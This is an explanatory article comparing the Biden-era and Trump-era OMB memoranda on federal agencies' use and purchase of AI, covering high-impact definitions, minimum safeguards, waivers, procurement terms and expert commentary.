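# The April 2025 White House memos on federal use and purchase of AI (M-25-21 and M-25-22)

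## Federal AI rules before April 2025

On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on artificial intelligence. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. They replaced two Biden administration memoranda, M-24-10 (March 2024) and M-24-18 (September 2024). Both pairs regulate private companies only through contracts with agencies. The rules cover uses as different as predictive maintenance, detecting fraud in benefit claims, and assigning risk scores to people in immigration detention.

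### The legal force of an OMB memorandum

OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the president's budget, and its director issues memoranda that the heads of departments and agencies must follow. When OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, one commenter doubted that it had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 written submissions. It relied on two recent statutes about AI in government and on its much older authority to set binding policy for agencies' information technology.

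Other commenters wanted penalties, such as tying an agency's budget approval to its compliance. OMB declined to commit to any in advance because neither the statutes nor the president's orders specified them. The memoranda therefore bind agencies, but enforcement stays within the executive branch and depends on how strongly OMB chooses to press agencies to comply.

The public cannot enforce M-24-10, which Shalanda Young signed as OMB director. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) states in a footnote that the memo covers only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A person who loses a benefit because of a system that the agency never tested cannot sue the agency for violating M-24-10. That person can still invoke the Constitution's guarantee of due process or the Administrative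 Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, because the memo added safeguards without replacing existing law.

### What Congress requires of any president

Two statutes require OMB to issue AI guidance, so a president cannot simply abolish it. Both appear as notes to the U.S. Code section titled *Responsibility of Director*.

The AI in Government Act, in force since December 27, 2020, gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on AI. The memorandum must inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI and recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security. It must also identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects on groups that federal law protects. OMB has to update the memorandum at least every two years for ten years. Within 180 days of each version, every agency must publish a plan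 to comply or a written statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to. OMB issued the required memorandum, M-24-10, two and a half years after the September 2021 deadline.

The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 extended federal AI rules to purchasing. It gave OMB a year to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow the guidance on use, protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns the government's data, and secure AI systems against tampering. This requirement expires in December 2027. The act also requires each agency to keep an AI use case inventory, a list of the specific ways it uses or plans to use AI, and to publish what it lawfully can. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement, and the act does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

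These laws require OMB to issue guidance but leave much of its content to OMB. Congress asked OMB to "recommend approaches" and "identify best practices". OMB itself chose in 2024 to set mandatory safeguards and require agencies to stop using AI that doesn't meet them. Congress had not required either, so a later OMB could choose differently.

Executive Order 13960, which Donald Trump signed on December 3, 2020, near the end of his first term, is the other inheritance. It set nine principles for agencies' use of AI outside defense and national security. Agencies had to:

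- obey the law and respect American values when they use AI
- use it where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks
- make sure that it works accurately and dependably
- protect it against failures and attacks
- keep its workings and results clear enough for people to understand
- define who is responsible for it and document how they use it
- test it at regular intervals
- tell the public and Congress about their use of it
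- answer for putting safeguards in place

Most of these are too general to settle a hard case, but the order also set specific requirements. Each agency had to name a responsible official, list its non-classified and non-sensitive AI uses every year, and draw up plans to fix or retire any that conflicted with the order. Much of what people later took for Joe Biden's policy began with this order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) credited Trump's order with starting the inventories and Biden's with enhancing them. Biden never rescinded the 2020 order, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites it.

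### M-24-10: rules for using AI

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, covered much more than the government's own use of AI. One part directed OMB to write the guidance that Congress had been waiting for. OMB released a draft two days later and the final version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024.

M-24-10 gave every agency 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), an official who would promote AI, oversee its risks and keep the inventory. The CFO Act agencies, the 24 large departments and agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer, had to give the post to someone of senior executive rank, convene a board of senior officials on AI and publish a strategy for using AI. The memo covered independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. It did not apply to AI inside a national security system, a legally defined class of military, intelligence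 and related computer systems.

Its core was a set of safeguards for two categories of AI. AI was *rights-impacting* if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, such as access to housing, credit or jobs; or their access to critical government services. AI was *safety-impacting* if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. The safeguards required depended on how the AI was used, so the same language model might need no extra safeguards to summarize meeting notes but all of them to screen asylum claims.

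Young appended two lists of purposes that counted as safety-impacting or rights-impacting unless the agency showed otherwise. The first included controlling dams and electrical grids and choosing when to summon first responders. The second included facial recognition by law enforcement, predictions of reoffending, hiring and firing, and tenant screening. Medical diagnosis was on both lists. The lists applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a looser test than the "principal basis" test in the actual definitions. A CAIO could therefore find that a listed use did not meet the definition. This finding, called a determination, required a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and the CAIO had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

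Some commenters had asked for an exhaustive list instead, or for tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both. It argued that risk depends heavily on context, that no list could cover everything the federal government does, and that a single threshold was simpler than several tiers.

Nine safeguards, which the memo called minimum practices, applied to both categories. Before using the AI, an agency had to:

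- complete an impact assessment of the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data
- test it in conditions as close as possible to those of real use
- have the results reviewed by someone who had no direct part in developing it

While using it, the agency had to:

- monitor it for loss of performance and for changes in its effects
- review the risks at least once a year, with fresh testing
- reduce any new risks, and stop using the AI if it could not bring them down to an acceptable level
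- train the people who operate it
- identify decisions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight
- give the public notice and documentation in plain language

Agencies had to meet six more requirements for rights-impacting AI. Before using a system, an agency had to check whether it performed markedly worse for some demographic groups or used other data as a stand-in for a trait such as race, and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It also had to consult the affected communities. While the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it for discrimination, notify people when the AI contributed to a decision against them, offer human review to those who contested the result, and let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable. The last three requirements, which would have been the most visible to an ordinary applicant, were heavily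 qualified. The opt-out, for example, did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a particular use a nonrenewable extension of up to a year. The CAIO could also waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular use, in writing, after finding that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Readers of the draft had worried about how much discretion this gave a single agency official. In response, OMB let CAIOs keep the power but required them to recertify waivers every year and required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

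### M-24-18: rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, and they cannot assess a system if its vendor will not explain how it works. OMB signed M-24-18 on September 24, 2024, in response to the 2022 act and nine months after the act's deadline. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), as the memo is titled, set out what agencies had to obtain from vendors to meet M-24-10.

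For rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, agencies had to disclose the planned use, where practicable, in the solicitation (the published invitation to bid). Contracts had to give the agency enough information and access to test the system, and could not bar the agency from disclosing the results. To the greatest extent practicable, vendors also had to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or on a schedule based on their severity. For generative AI bought for general use across an agency, vendors further had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI-generated, document how they had trained the model, and provide the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ordinary commercial software with some AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, was exempt.

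The memo also aimed to influence what the industry sells. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) put federal purchasing at more than $750 billion a year, making the government the largest single buyer in the US economy. The government spent over $100 billion on information technology in 2023. If a buyer that large requires test results or portable data, vendors have a reason to build products that provide them, and other customers may benefit without any law regulating the vendors.

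Young wrote of "shaping and diversifying the AI marketplace", and most of the terms meant to do this concerned vendor lock-in, where an agency depends so heavily on one supplier that switching becomes too costly. Where relevant and practicable, contracts had to require vendors to train agency staff, keep data and models portable, and grant the government rights to code and models first produced under the contract. They also had to provide for transparent pricing, including cloud services that charge no fee for moving data elsewhere. Contracting officers had considerable discretion over what was relevant and practicable, so the effect on the market would have depended on how often they insisted on these terms.

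Agencies had to bring contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance with the memo by December 1, 2024, less than ten weeks after it appeared. For other AI contracts, the terms applied only to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, and to extensions of existing contracts after that date.

### How far agencies had got by January 2025

Some departments named chief AI officers before M-24-10 required them to. The Department of Homeland Security gave the title to its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, in September 2023, and the Justice Department appointed the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer in February 2024. The other large agencies followed in 2024, often by adding the role to an existing official's duties, as the memo allowed.

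The compliance plans, due in September 2024, went less well. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that had supported M-24-10's requirements, criticized the plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

In December 2024, FedScoop (2024) reported that the inventories listed 1,757 AI uses at 37 agencies, up from 710 uses a year earlier. Of these 1,757 uses, 227 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. After late submissions, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of January 23, 2025. About one in six of these (351) were rights-impacting, safety-impacting, or both. Part of the growth since 2023 is probably due to better reporting, because OMB expanded the reporting process for 2024. The count leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies by design, as FedScoop pointed out.

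Agencies had until December 1 to put the safeguards in place, but 206 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses received extensions of up to a year, according to the official *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. That is about nine in ten of the 227 such uses reported in mid-December. A use needed an extension if it lacked even one safeguard, and many had some in place. *AI in Action*, a report by the interagency Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, found that by December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Even so, the *Inventories Reference* lists both, along with the mitigation of emerging risks, among the safeguards for which agencies most often requested more time. Protections for individuals were less common, and nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for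 appealing or opting out. No comparable breakdown exists for the uses that agencies added by late January, so the share of the final 351 that met every safeguard is unknown.

### The change of administration

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies were still bound by M-24-10 and M-24-18, because the memoranda were also based on the statutes of 2020 and 2022. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order started a review of everything the government had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise the two memoranda to match.

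That period ended on March 24, one day after M-24-18's general terms began to apply to new solicitations. OMB issued the replacements on April 3, 70 days after the order.

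## The new rules for using AI: M-25-21

Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, signed M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its cover pages urge agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". The binding detail is in the appendix, which keeps much of M-24-10. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls chief AI officers (CAIOs) "change agents and AI advocates". Under the memo, they also still oversee compliance, keep the inventory and grant waivers.

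### When a use counts as high-impact

M-25-21 merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, *high-impact AI*. An agency first asks whether the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. If so, it asks whether that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
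- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, such as valuable property and sensitive or classified government information

OMB did not define "principal basis", and many of the hard cases depend on its meaning. An output need only be *a* principal basis, so a model's score can qualify even if an official weighs it against other strong evidence. But OMB acknowledges in a footnote that an agency may use AI in a sensitive process without the output being a principal basis for the result. Agencies can disagree about which uses qualify. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said AI supporting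 the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, although M-25-21 lists hiring among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

Human oversight alone does not keep a use of AI from being high-impact. A model that recommends denials can still be high-impact even if a caseworker signs every one. If the official decides on other evidence, however, the model's output may no longer be a principal basis for the decision. The memo gives no way to measure how much officials rely on the output, such as how often they depart from it.

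The new definition is narrower than Young's definitions in some ways and wider in others. It leaves out harm to the climate or environment. It also drops the word "potential" from the old definition of safety-impacting AI, which included anything with the "potential" to affect safety significantly. But a decision that affects rights no longer has to concern a specific person or entity, which makes it easier to include, for example, a crime forecast that sends police to a neighborhood.

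M-25-21 also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control
- movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
- attack or active defense that could seriously injure people
- hazardous chemicals and biological agents
- design, construction or testing of structures and equipment whose failure would endanger people
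- medical devices, diagnosis, treatment and health insurance
- access to government facilities and their security
- sanctions and trade controls
- blocking or limiting protected speech
- law enforcement, including facial recognition, crime forecasts and parole decisions
- risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country
- biometric identification of people in public spaces
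- federal services and benefits, including eligibility, fraud detection and penalties
- federal hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal
- translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision

Young's two lists had 28 entries between them. The new list is shorter partly because some entries were merged, but it also omits several subjects: elections, education, child custody, detecting emotion or deception, choosing whom to audit, and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. A use that is no longer listed can still meet the definition. For example, a model that decides who gets into an educational program can qualify because it affects access to education. But the agency has to recognize this on its own, and nobody has to write a justification if it decides otherwise.

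For a use on the list, an official who concludes that it does not meet the definition must put that determination in writing and notify the CAIO. M-25-21 is clearly looser here than its predecessor, M-24-10, which reserved the determination to the CAIO and required the CAIO to assess the system's risks and report to OMB. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination, in line with a general instruction to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". The CAIO can overrule the official at any time. The main text requires CAIOs to give determinations to OMB on request, while the table of deadlines at the end calls for annual reports. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

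The presumption itself may also be weaker. M-24-10's lists applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. M-25-21's list applies to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency that considers its model only advisory could argue that the presumption does not apply and that it has nothing to document. The footnote on sensitive processes supports the opposite reading, because it treats a use as falling within a listed category even when its output is not a principal basis. That reading fits the rest of the memo better, but OMB did not settle the question explicitly.

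### The seven minimum practices

For every high-impact use, OMB requires agencies to:

1. Test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test in other ways, for example by querying the system and observing its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when to reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
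3. Monitor the AI in use for failures of performance or security and for possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public give feedback on the AI, "where appropriate", and use it in decisions.

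The first two practices are firm requirements. The agency decides when the last two apply, and those two matter most to people outside it. However, M-25-21 extends human review and public consultation to uses that affect only safety, while M-24-10 required them only for rights-impacting AI.

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had put the practices in place. M-25-21 is stricter than M-24-10 in that it has no provision for extensions like those OMB granted under the earlier memo. But Vought rescinded M-24-10 immediately, so for a year the old safeguards no longer applied to AI already in use and the new deadline had not arrived.

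### Pilots and waivers

Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies must still apply them where practicable. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but the memo sets no number of people or months. The CAIO must certify the pilot, and the agency must track the certification centrally. When possible, the agency must give people who may interact with the AI enough notice to decide whether to take part. Young had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but exempted only controlled testing and the evaluation of products an agency was thinking of buying. Under M-25-21, an agency can use a pilot to make real decisions about people. Agencies must publish summaries of determinations and waivers, but not of pilot certifications.

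A CAIO can also waive one or more practices for a particular use. The old and new memos set the same test for a waiver, word for word, including the phrase "unacceptable impediment". Under both, only the CAIO can grant a waiver, and the CAIO must recertify each one every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. In *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a comparison of the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Clara Langevin nevertheless describes the new standard as "broader, more permissive" because it allows a waiver when compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment".

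Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) presents the publication of waivers as a new safeguard, but M-24-10 already required it.

### The inventory and its exceptions

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The Defense Department must still apply the minimum practices to its high-impact uses, but the intelligence agencies are exempt from those too. M-25-21, like M-24-10, excludes AI inside national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, ordered a separate policy for that AI within 90 days, modeled on M-25-21 where appropriate, and replaced Biden's directive on the subject.

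M-24-10 had required agencies to publish totals for the AI uses they did not list individually in the inventory, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those complied with its rules. M-25-21 dropped this, so OMB no longer requires even a total from the Defense Department.

The memo leaves the inventory's questions to later instructions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares the questions for 2024 and 2025 and shows that OMB still asks about safeguards, but only for high-impact uses that an agency has already deployed. OMB removed the question of whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and reworded one about a "fallback and escalation process" to ask about appeals.

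Counted from April 3, 2025, the main deadlines were:

- June 2, 2025: name or retain a CAIO
- July 2, 2025: convene a governance board (CFO Act agencies only)
- September 30, 2025: publish a compliance plan and, for CFO Act agencies, an AI strategy
- December 29, 2025: update internal policies and adopt one on generative AI
- April 3, 2026: document the minimum practices and publish determinations and waivers

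Brookings dates the memo to April 15, 2025 and the compliance deadline to April 15, 2026, in both cases 12 days late.

### A fraud model under both memos

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to score claims for possible fraud, and staff suspend payment on the highest-scoring claims. Fraud detection in government services is on both memos' lists. If staff rely on the score alone, it is clearly a principal basis for the decision, and the use is high-impact even if an investigator later clears the claim.

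If an investigator reads each flagged file and then decides based on its contents, the agency can argue that the score only set the order in which files were reviewed. Under M-24-10, the CAIO personally had to assess the system's risks before accepting that argument, whereas under M-25-21 an official in the fraud program might accept it and notify the CAIO.

If the use remains high-impact, a claimant whose payment stops can still get a human review and appeal, when appropriate. But M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to tell the claimant that AI led to the decision. Young had required that notice for decisions against a person, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. The notice had to say how to contact the agency and, where applicable, explain the right to appeal. Other laws may still require a letter about the suspended payment, but the letter need not mention the model,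 so the claimant may not know there is a score to challenge.

M-25-21 also dropped the right to opt out of AI and have a human instead, but this claimant never had that right, because M-24-10 exempted AI used solely against fraud. If the model had also helped decide eligibility, the exemption would not have applied, and the claimant would have lost the opt-out as well.

### What OMB kept, dropped and added

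| Provision | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using non-compliant AI | From December 1, 2024 | From April 3, 2026 | Kept |
| Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training | Required | Required, in less detail | Kept |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept |
| Waiver test and published summaries | Required | Same | Kept |
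| Notice to the public and to people harmed | Required | None outside pilots | Dropped |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Separate monitoring for discrimination | Required | Part of general monitoring | Dropped |
| The words "equity" and "bias" | Used repeatedly | Absent | Dropped |
| Presumptions for elections and education | Listed | Not listed | Dropped |
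| Exemption for pilots | None | Yes | Added |
| Cost analysis and signed acceptance of risk | Not required | Required | Added |

Langevin's comparison table identifies many of the same changes but overstates two. It describes appeals as replacing human review, though M-25-21 provides for both. It also describes periodic reassessment as replacing continuous monitoring. M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring but drops the requirement to review and retest the AI at least once a year.

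### The dispute over the cuts

The fullest legal analysis of the two memos is *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), by Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to M-24-10 while at the Biden White House, and Andrew Selbst, a law professor. They were struck mostly by how much of M-24-10 survived, including the definition of AI, the CAIOs, the inventory and the ban on non-compliant uses.

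They attribute this partly to the statutes and Trump's own 2020 order, and partly to the purpose of such a memo. They call it an "intermediate instrument", a document that turns broad principles into steps that agencies can follow and OMB can check. OMB could not write a separate rule for each of some 2,000 AI uses, so any administration would need something similar, though it could take a different form. Canada, for example, has its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines the safeguards that apply.

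Friedler and Selbst are cautious about interpreting the cuts. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and some of the cut text may have been explanation that agencies no longer needed. Under M-24-10, for instance, agencies had to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, while under M-25-21 they only have to compare it with existing processes. The change could reflect tighter editing or a lower standard. Even the separate duty to monitor for discrimination might have looked redundant once the two categories were merged.

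Friedler and Selbst are more confident about two changes. By removing notice and opt-outs, OMB moved away from protections that individuals could invoke and toward managing risk across a whole system, as the European Union's AI Act largely does. OMB also narrowed its concern with discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to correct disparities that led to "unlawful discrimination or harmful bias" or that reduced equity. M-25-21 refers only to discrimination that is already unlawful and calls for "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst think this narrowing was probably deliberate.

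M-25-21 and the memo it replaced, M-24-10, define the risks of AI with nearly the same list of qualities, but M-25-21 drops "equity", which had appeared between "safety" and "fairness". Both memos also list ways AI can cause harm. M-24-10 included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", which M-25-21 changes to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new phrase is slightly longer, so brevity cannot explain the change.

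The missing word "effect" matters because of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Algorithms often cause this kind of harm, since a model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input. In Executive Order 14281, signed later in April 2025, Trump declared that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not current law, but they consider it a serious problem that the government has adopted this view as its official position.

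Suppose the fraud model wrongly flags one ethnic group twice as often as another. M-24-10 required the agency to look for that disparity and correct it if it amounted to harmful bias, even if it was legal. Under M-25-21, an agency that follows the president's view of the law could conclude that the disparity is not unlawful discrimination. The agency would then not have to correct the disparity, though it might still have to fix the model if it made too many mistakes overall.

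## The new rules for buying AI: M-25-22

An agency that buys its fraud model from a vendor can test and monitor it only as far as the contract allows. M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets out what such contracts must cover. It replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memo on buying AI.

### Which purchases it covers

M-25-22 applies to contracts awarded under solicitations that agencies issue on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo. It also applies to an older contract if the agency uses an option to renew or extend it after that date. M-24-18 lapsed on April 3, so for the next 180 days neither memo's contract terms applied to new solicitations.

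Unlike Young's memo, M-25-22 set no deadline for bringing existing contracts into compliance, so an older contract for high-impact AI can run on its original terms until renewal. The agency still had to have M-25-21's safeguards in place by April 3, 2026. If the old contract did not entitle the agency to the necessary documents, it had to rely on the vendor to provide them voluntarily.

The memo does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, or most AI for research. It also keeps M-24-18's exception for any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. To apply this exception, an agency asks whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling probably meets both tests and is exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI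 functions is probably covered. An agency that pays extra for an AI assistant inside its office software would have to decide which of these it is buying.

The memo also doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, when the contract doesn't require it. Young gave the example of a vendor that writes a report on which roads to build first and uses an AI model to forecast traffic. Agencies must still consider whether a particular solicitation should require bidders to disclose such use.

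### One purchase, from planning to closeout

If the benefits agency buys its fraud model under M-25-22, the memo gives it both binding instructions and advice. Phrases such as "to the greatest extent practicable" soften several of the binding instructions.

| Stage | The agency must | The agency should |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, estimate whether any is high-impact; identify risks to the nine principles of Executive Order 13960 | Convene a team with expertise in areas such as purchasing, security, privacy, civil rights and law |
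| Market research | No binding duty | Look beyond established vendors; see products demonstrated in realistic conditions |
| Solicitation | Disclose a likely high-impact use, when practicable; tell bidders what documentation they will owe; include terms on data and intellectual property | Ask for protections against vendor lock-in |
| Selection | Test the proposed systems, as far as practicable | Check the proposals for new risks |
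| Contract | Require compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses; secure the ability to test and monitor; include protections against lock-in | Keep its test data from the vendor |
| Operation | Authorize the system's security before deployment; oversee the system as the contract provides | Review periodically whether the system is worth its cost and risk; decide what would justify retiring it |
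| Closeout | No binding duty | Arrange the transfer of data and any continuing access |

The early estimate determines what the agency tells bidders. If the agency expects to stop payments based on the fraud score, it must warn vendors that they will have to supply documentation, for example for the impact assessment. If it doesn't foresee this use, it may have to negotiate for the documents after signing the contract.

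A footnote in M-25-22 makes that mistake more likely. It paraphrases high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". A score that an investigator weighs equally with the claimant's file could be a principal basis without being the primary one. The footnote also adopts M-25-21's definition, so that wording should prevail. But a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 could fail to recognize some systems as high-impact.

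When the agency evaluates the fraud model independently, it must use data it has defined itself, such as past claims whose outcomes it knows. It should keep those claims from the vendor. If the vendor tuned the model to them, the agency would learn little from good results about how the model handles new claims. Young had asked for this only "to the extent practicable", a qualifier that Vought removed. The agency can also let the vendor do the testing, but it must monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify, if practicable.

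M-24-18 protected an agency's freedom to disclose test results, but M-25-22 protects only "internally disclosing" the vendor's test methods and results. A vendor could therefore ask for a contract term that keeps the fraud model's error rates from the public.

### The terms that matter most to vendors

Every contract must make clear what the government owns and what the vendor owns. Each agency also needs a process for settling these questions, and Vought lists what it should cover. One item is a permanent ban on using non-public agency data, or the AI's outputs, to train commercially or publicly available models without the agency's explicit consent. The vendor of the fraud model could not, for example, use the agency's claims to improve a version it sells to insurers.

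M-24-18 already contained this ban in nearly the same words, as a best practice, although Brookings presents it as new. M-25-22 makes the ban somewhat firmer by including it in the process that every agency must have, though the wording is still "should". It also narrows the ban to non-public data.

M-25-22 keeps more of the Biden administration's protections against vendor lock-in than of its other protections. It retains most of the lock-in terms in M-24-18, including data portability and rights in code produced under the contract, but omits the earlier memo's reference to fees for moving data elsewhere.

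A vendor may also add AI features to a product after the agency has bought it. Young advised agencies to require notice before this happened, but Vought advises them to consider requiring it, where relevant.

The preference for American AI is new. M-25-22 makes it federal policy, within the limits of existing law, to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States. But it sets no quota and makes no allowance for higher prices. It also does not define American-made AI, so it is unclear whether a foreign model that anyone can download would count after a US company adapts it.

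### What OMB dropped from M-24-18

M-25-22 does not mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Young had referred agencies to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI's risks, and had advised them to have vendors submit facial recognition systems to NIST's tests where feasible.

M-25-22 also drops the binding requirements for generative AI bought for general use, including those on labeling, training documentation and red-teaming. Another dropped requirement was that vendors use best efforts to remove known child sexual abuse material from their training data. Instead, OMB promised to write "playbooks" on particular types of AI, including generative AI and biometrics.

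The environmental provisions only advised agencies to consider generative AI's energy and water use and carbon emissions. Dropping M-24-18's rule on reporting serious incidents probably matters more. M-25-22 does not specifically require contracts to include such a rule, so a vendor that discovers its fraud model has been flagging valid claims may not have to report it.

### Purchasing as a tool of policy

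In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2025) argues that M-25-22 largely abandons "procurement as policy", M-24-18's attempt to shape the wider market through federal demand, including demand for better ways of measuring AI. She thinks the new memo aims mainly at buying AI faster and more cheaply, with good terms on data and intellectual property. On lock-in, however, she sees OMB building on Biden's policy.

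Goodman overstates how much OMB removed. She writes that the testing requirements for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI are gone, but contracts must still let agencies test the AI and ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses. A company that wants to sell the fraud model still has to support testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring. She also describes NIST's framework as mandatory under M-24-18, but that memo cited it as a source of "more specific advice and best practices".

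Her argument about the wider market is stronger. M-25-21's safeguards apply only to high-impact uses, whereas M-24-18's rules on generative AI covered general-purpose models that companies also sell to private customers. Each agency can devise its own tests, with no shared standard or guaranteed right to publish the results, so other buyers may learn little from them. Brookings is more optimistic because vendors rarely keep separate standards for government and private customers. That is plausible for data portability or clear licenses, but less so for tests built around one agency's claims.

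### The "woke AI" order and M-26-04

The administration soon used federal purchasing to influence AI models after all, but for a different purpose. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate on factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

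OMB told agencies how to apply the order in M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11. It supplements M-25-22 and covers any language model that an agency buys, whether or not the use is high-impact, except in national security systems. Agencies must ask vendors for at least:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model
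- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's own tests for bias or an account of changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The agency should make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

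M-26-04 brought back some of the documentation on training and testing that M-25-22 had dropped, mainly to check models for political bias. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the newer memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The memo's text supports both objections, since it lets agencies rely on vendors' own tests and only advises them to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable".

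### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, so it can write OMB's requirements into many agencies' purchases at once. M-25-22 gave it 100 days to plan public buying guides and 200 days, until October 2025, to build an internal repository of tools and resources, which could include standard clauses. In December, Vought wrote that GSA's sample terms would go into a shared repository "when available".

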